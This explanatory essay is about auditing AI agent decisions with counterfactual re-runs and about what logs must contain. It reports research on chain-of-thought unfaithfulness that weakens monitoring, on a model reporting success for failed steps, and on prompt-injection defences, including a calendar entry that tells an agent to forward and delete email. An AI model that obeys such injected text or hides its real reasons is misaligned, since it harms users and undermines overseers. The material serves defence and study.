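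A decision relied on an input if it would have been different, or less likely, without that input. That is a claim about runs that never took place, so no record of the actual run can establish it. The auditor has to run the model again with a changed context.

### Changing one input

The auditor takes the recorded context, replaces the new account number with the supplier's old one, and leaves everything else unchanged. The auditor then runs the model many times on each version, with a new random seed each time. In an invented example, the model answers "hold" in 92 of 100 runs with the new number and in 11 of 100 with the old one. The new number therefore raises the rate of holds by 81 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

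Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a formula from epidemiology to turn such rates into a share of the answers:

R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with.

Here R is (92 − 11)/92, so the changed details influenced at least 88% of the holds. This assumes that the model reaches "hold" without the details' influence no more often when they are present than when they are absent. The true share may be higher, because the details may also have influenced some runs that would have ended in "hold" without them.

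The experiment measures the agent's behaviour in general, so it can't show whether the disputed hold was one of the 88%. Repeating the run with its original seed doesn't fully solve this, because once the model's reasoning differs from the original, the same random numbers select among different words.

The auditor should restore the old account number rather than just delete the new one, because the model might hold the invoice if the number is missing. If the covering email announces new bank details, the auditor also has to change that sentence, or it will contradict the restored number. The auditor should choose the edits and the number of runs in advance, to prevent the kind of selection that makes re-runs misleading.

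In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of investigation. Their software finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and collects 30 responses to each version. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model, although they had no effect on what the code did.

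An investigation cost one to two dollars, and the team found no obvious shortcut. They gave another model three tools for reading the target model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour, but none of the tools improved its predictions.

A rougher test needs only a few runs. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) remove a piece of information that points to a certain answer and run the model four times. They count the information as influential if the model gave that answer originally but gives it at most once in the four runs. If the true rate of that answer without the bank details is 11%, this test would identify them as influential about 94% of the time, but it would reveal little about how strong the influence was.

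### When either of two causes is enough

Removing one input at a time can miss a real cause. Suppose the invoice has new bank details and also came from a misspelled email address. Again with invented figures, the auditor might find this:

| Context | Holds in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| New bank details and misspelled address | 95 |
| Old bank details and misspelled address | 93 |
| New bank details and correct address | 92 |
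| Old bank details and correct address | 10 |

The last row shows that the hold depended on at least one of the two problems being present. Correcting either problem alone changes almost nothing, so an auditor who stopped after the first three rows would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored both.

Testing every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, so testing each one 100 times would take 102,400 runs. The auditor can instead focus on the inputs named in the dispute and remove together those that support the same answer. Zhou and colleagues' basic test removes only one piece at a time, and they acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it.

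Another approach is to look for a minimal reason, a set of inputs that is enough to produce the decision and from which nothing can be dropped. The invoice has two, the bank details alone and the address alone. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) tests how well models find minimal reasons in artificial decision problems where software can check the answer exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the exact reason in 58% of cases, and often failed by naming one feature too many. Telling it to drop any feature whose removal left the decision unchanged raised this to 75%. An auditor could use a model to propose reasons, but should check each one by running the test.

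### What the record must contain

A log of hashes is enough to detect tampering, but nobody can run a model on a hash. The auditor needs the contents, and needs them in enough detail to recreate the moment of decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, lists six preconditions for such a replay:

1. The exact model, including its version or checkpoint.
2. The full context, including the descriptions of the tools and any relevant memory.
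3. The seed or sampling settings, or a statement of how much the output can vary.
4. What any monitoring system was shown.
5. The permissions and policy in force.
6. Enough about the environment and the tools' effects to return to the same point.

In the invoice case, the last item includes what the bank's directory would have returned on the day. If the agent queries the live directory during the replay, it may get a different answer. The replay must also stop before any payment, or running it 100 times will send the supplier 100 payments.

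The test compares frequencies, so it can tolerate small rounding differences better than exact re-execution can. But it still requires access to the same model. If the company rented the model and the provider has since withdrawn it, testing a newer version would show only how that version behaves.

Solozobov scored four existing records with a tool that checks twelve fields, and found that none met the preconditions. Two were public records of agents at work, one was a genuine log from a testing program run with a mock model, and one was an artificial example. The four records scored 0.458, 0.458, 0.667 and 0.833 out of 1.

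The uniform failure isn't very informative, because no record could have passed. The tool never gives full marks for the field on policy and replay. It also checks only some of the six preconditions, and Solozobov didn't attempt any replays. None of the three real records identified the exact version of the model, which is a more useful finding. Four records are too few to show how common this is, and nobody had prepared the public ones as evidence. A company can fix this fault by adding one field to its log.

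### Replaying a running agent

An agent's software can also run the test before an action takes place. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, use it against hidden instructions in emails, web pages and other material that an agent fetches. Whenever a tool returns a result, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and compares what the agent proposes to do next under four conditions:

| | Tool result as received | Suspected instructions removed |
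|---|---|---|
| User's real request | original | cleaned |
| Fixed test question in its place | probe | cleaned probe |

The software does not carry out the actions proposed in these replays. The most important comparison is along the top row. If the agent proposes to forward the supplier's correspondence to a stranger, and the proposal disappears when the software removes a hidden sentence from the invoice, the proposal depended on that sentence. The test question is whether the tool result contains an attempt to direct the agent, and it helps locate the text to remove. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both rows show dependence. It also checks for a shift over three successive tool results, and for a suspicious proposal that reappears later.

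In one test, a calendar entry contained hidden instructions to read the user's unread email, forward it and delete the evidence. Without the hidden text, the agent still proposed its first two actions, looking up a contact and creating a lunch appointment, but no longer proposed the third, reading the unread email. AgentSentry blocked that third action and let the agent finish the appointment from the cleaned calendar entry.

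With AgentSentry, none of the 949 standard attacks succeeded against any of the three models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Without a defence, average success rates ranged from 26% to 39%. Attacks spread over many steps were harder to stop, and 11 of 96 succeeded. AgentSentry wrongly intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks and roughly doubled the time they took. Disabling the cleaning step in one group of tasks left AgentSentry with nothing to compare, and 22.5% of attacks succeeded.

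The team designed 36 attacks specifically to defeat AgentSentry. Of these, 19 worked on an undefended agent and 2 worked on a defended one. Both of those 2 attacks gave the agent a false recipient as an ordinary fact, with no instruction attached. A forged invoice with new bank details does the same. The resulting payment depends on the false account number, but every honest payment also depends on an account number, so a test of reliance can't show which number is true.

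AgentSentry normally runs one replay per condition, with settings that give the same output each time. One replay is enough to decide whether to block an action, but an auditor needs repeated runs to learn how strongly an input affected a decision.

### When the record outweighs the evidence

The same method can show that an agent relied on the wrong input. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies decision models, small and fast models that choose among fixed options such as "stop", "continue" or "buy". These models receive the agent's notes on what it has done and a current observation, such as the text on a screen. The two can conflict, for example when the agent notes that it pressed a button but the press had no effect.

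The team built five versions of each of 1,235 situations, drawn from phone screens, a text-based household game and a simulated online shop. The versions differed in whether the last step had worked, whether the notes listed it, and whether the notes marked it as successful. The team tested decider-4b, decider-12b, Kev-4B and the commercial model Jev in all three settings.

In all 12 combinations of model and setting, the agent's notes had a larger average effect on the decision than the observation did. When a step had failed but the notes recorded a success, the models stopped, moved on or bought in 53% to 100% of cases. In the shop, listing the agent's clicks in the notes typically made decider-4b about 40 times as likely to buy, while changing the page to show that the clicks had worked made it only about 2% more likely.

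Notes can be false even when the operator is honest. The team showed a language model the phone screen before and after each of 200 failed steps and asked it for a critical summary. The model reported success for 39% of the steps. Given one of these false summaries, three decision models declared the task finished 77% to 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 48% for accurate summaries.

A simple statistical test on the models' internal activity could often detect whether the step had worked, even when their decisions barely reflected it. The team used this signal to block unsupported decisions in working agents, which raised the share of tasks completed by 5 to 19 percentage points. The team had to calibrate the blocker on each agent's own activity. Because it made steps fail deliberately, the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in practice. The models are also much smaller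 than the ones a company might use for a full review of an invoice.

Suppose the harness has recorded "account confirmed with supplier" but the file of confirmations is empty. An auditor who finds both in the context can't tell from that alone whether the agent considered both. Rerunning the model without the note, and then with a confirmation added to the file, would show which of the two the agent relied on.

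### The model's own explanation

It would be easier to ask the model why it held the invoice, or to read the reasoning it wrote before answering, but either way the evidence is the model's own explanation. Researchers can test that explanation by finding out which inputs changed the answer and then checking whether the explanation mentions them.

Early results were poor. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned relying on a planted hint less than 20% of the time. Newer models have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven frontier models general-knowledge questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming any information the answer depended on. These are four of the results:

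| Model | Named the suggestion when it had changed the answer | Named it when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

By these figures, when Claude Opus 5.5 names an input in such a line, the odds that the input mattered become about five times higher. When it leaves an input out, the odds fall by less than a tenth, so the omission is almost no evidence that the input didn't matter. With GPT-5 mini, neither naming an input nor omitting it changes the odds much. The rates for invoices could be quite different from those for trivia.

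Training can help. Zhou and colleagues trained four small open models on examples labelled by the removal test, and all four then outperformed every frontier model tested, though one of the four still gave a wrong account in about one case in six.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A decision to hold or pay may not need written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that frontier models can complete tasks of more than three minutes about half the time without writing out their reasoning.

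A model's written reasoning can omit factors that influenced its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. Bürger and colleagues gave models a difficult medical diagnosis task and examined cases the models almost never got right without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and another clinical attribute at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned their influence. A model may need to write out one part of a problem while another factor affects the answer separately. The team expects reasoning to be more dependable when the model must spend many consecutive steps on a factor, but hasn't tested this.

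Whether a model's reasoning records the influence of information also depends on how that information arrives. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open-weight models hints about a user's preferences, such as political views. When an answer followed the hint, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. In all 15 models, it did so less often when the hint came from a tool than when the same words came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. This gap is relevant to invoices because they usually reach an agent through a tool.

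A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, was also asked to detect from the transcripts which answers had followed a hint. Including the written reasoning helped it slightly when the hint came from the user, but made no detectable difference when the hint came from a tool. Asking the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between user hints and tool hints in seven models and widened it in four. The study measured what the reasoning recorded and did not test whether the hint had caused each answer. Hints about preferences may also work differently from facts about a bank account.

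### Whether to log the reasoning

The case for logging a model's reasoning is that it sometimes contains evidence found nowhere else. Solozobov cites research in which models' written reasoning showed that deceptive behaviour was deliberate, and other work in which monitors that could read the reasoning caught more than monitors that saw only actions. An auditor can also use the reasoning to decide what to test. If it mentions the supplier's country, the auditor can change the country and run the model again. If the company deletes the reasoning, nobody can recover exactly what the model wrote, except perhaps by repeating the run precisely.

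There are also good reasons to leave it out. It adds to the private material the company has to protect, and readers may trust it too much. Zhou and colleagues warn that a user could take the line "RELIED ON: none" as proof that the model used only its own knowledge. They advise using such statements only alongside tests that remove the information.

In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) deliberately leaves out the agent's reasoning, arguing that including it would make decisions unrepeatable. Faramesh is a gateway that decides whether to allow, refuse or postpone each action an agent proposes. It applies fixed rules to the action in a canonical form, the policy version and the state of the system. Anyone who has these can repeat the decision and get the same result. In a test, 10,000 differently worded versions of the same request all produced the same hash.

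When the rules are fixed, testing whether a decision relied on a recorded input takes only one run per version of that input. The auditor changes the account number, applies the rules again and sees whether the result changes. But this test shows only why the gateway allowed or stopped the action, not why the agent proposed it. If the agent chose to hold the invoice and never proposed a payment, there would be no gateway decision to test.

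The company can reasonably keep the model's reasoning for a limited time, encrypted separately from the rest of the record and labelled as the model's own explanation. The most important requirement, confirming new bank details, shouldn't depend on the model at all. If the payment system compares the bank account with the one on file and refuses to pay a new account without confirmation, the company can show exactly what caused a refusal, regardless of the model's reasoning.
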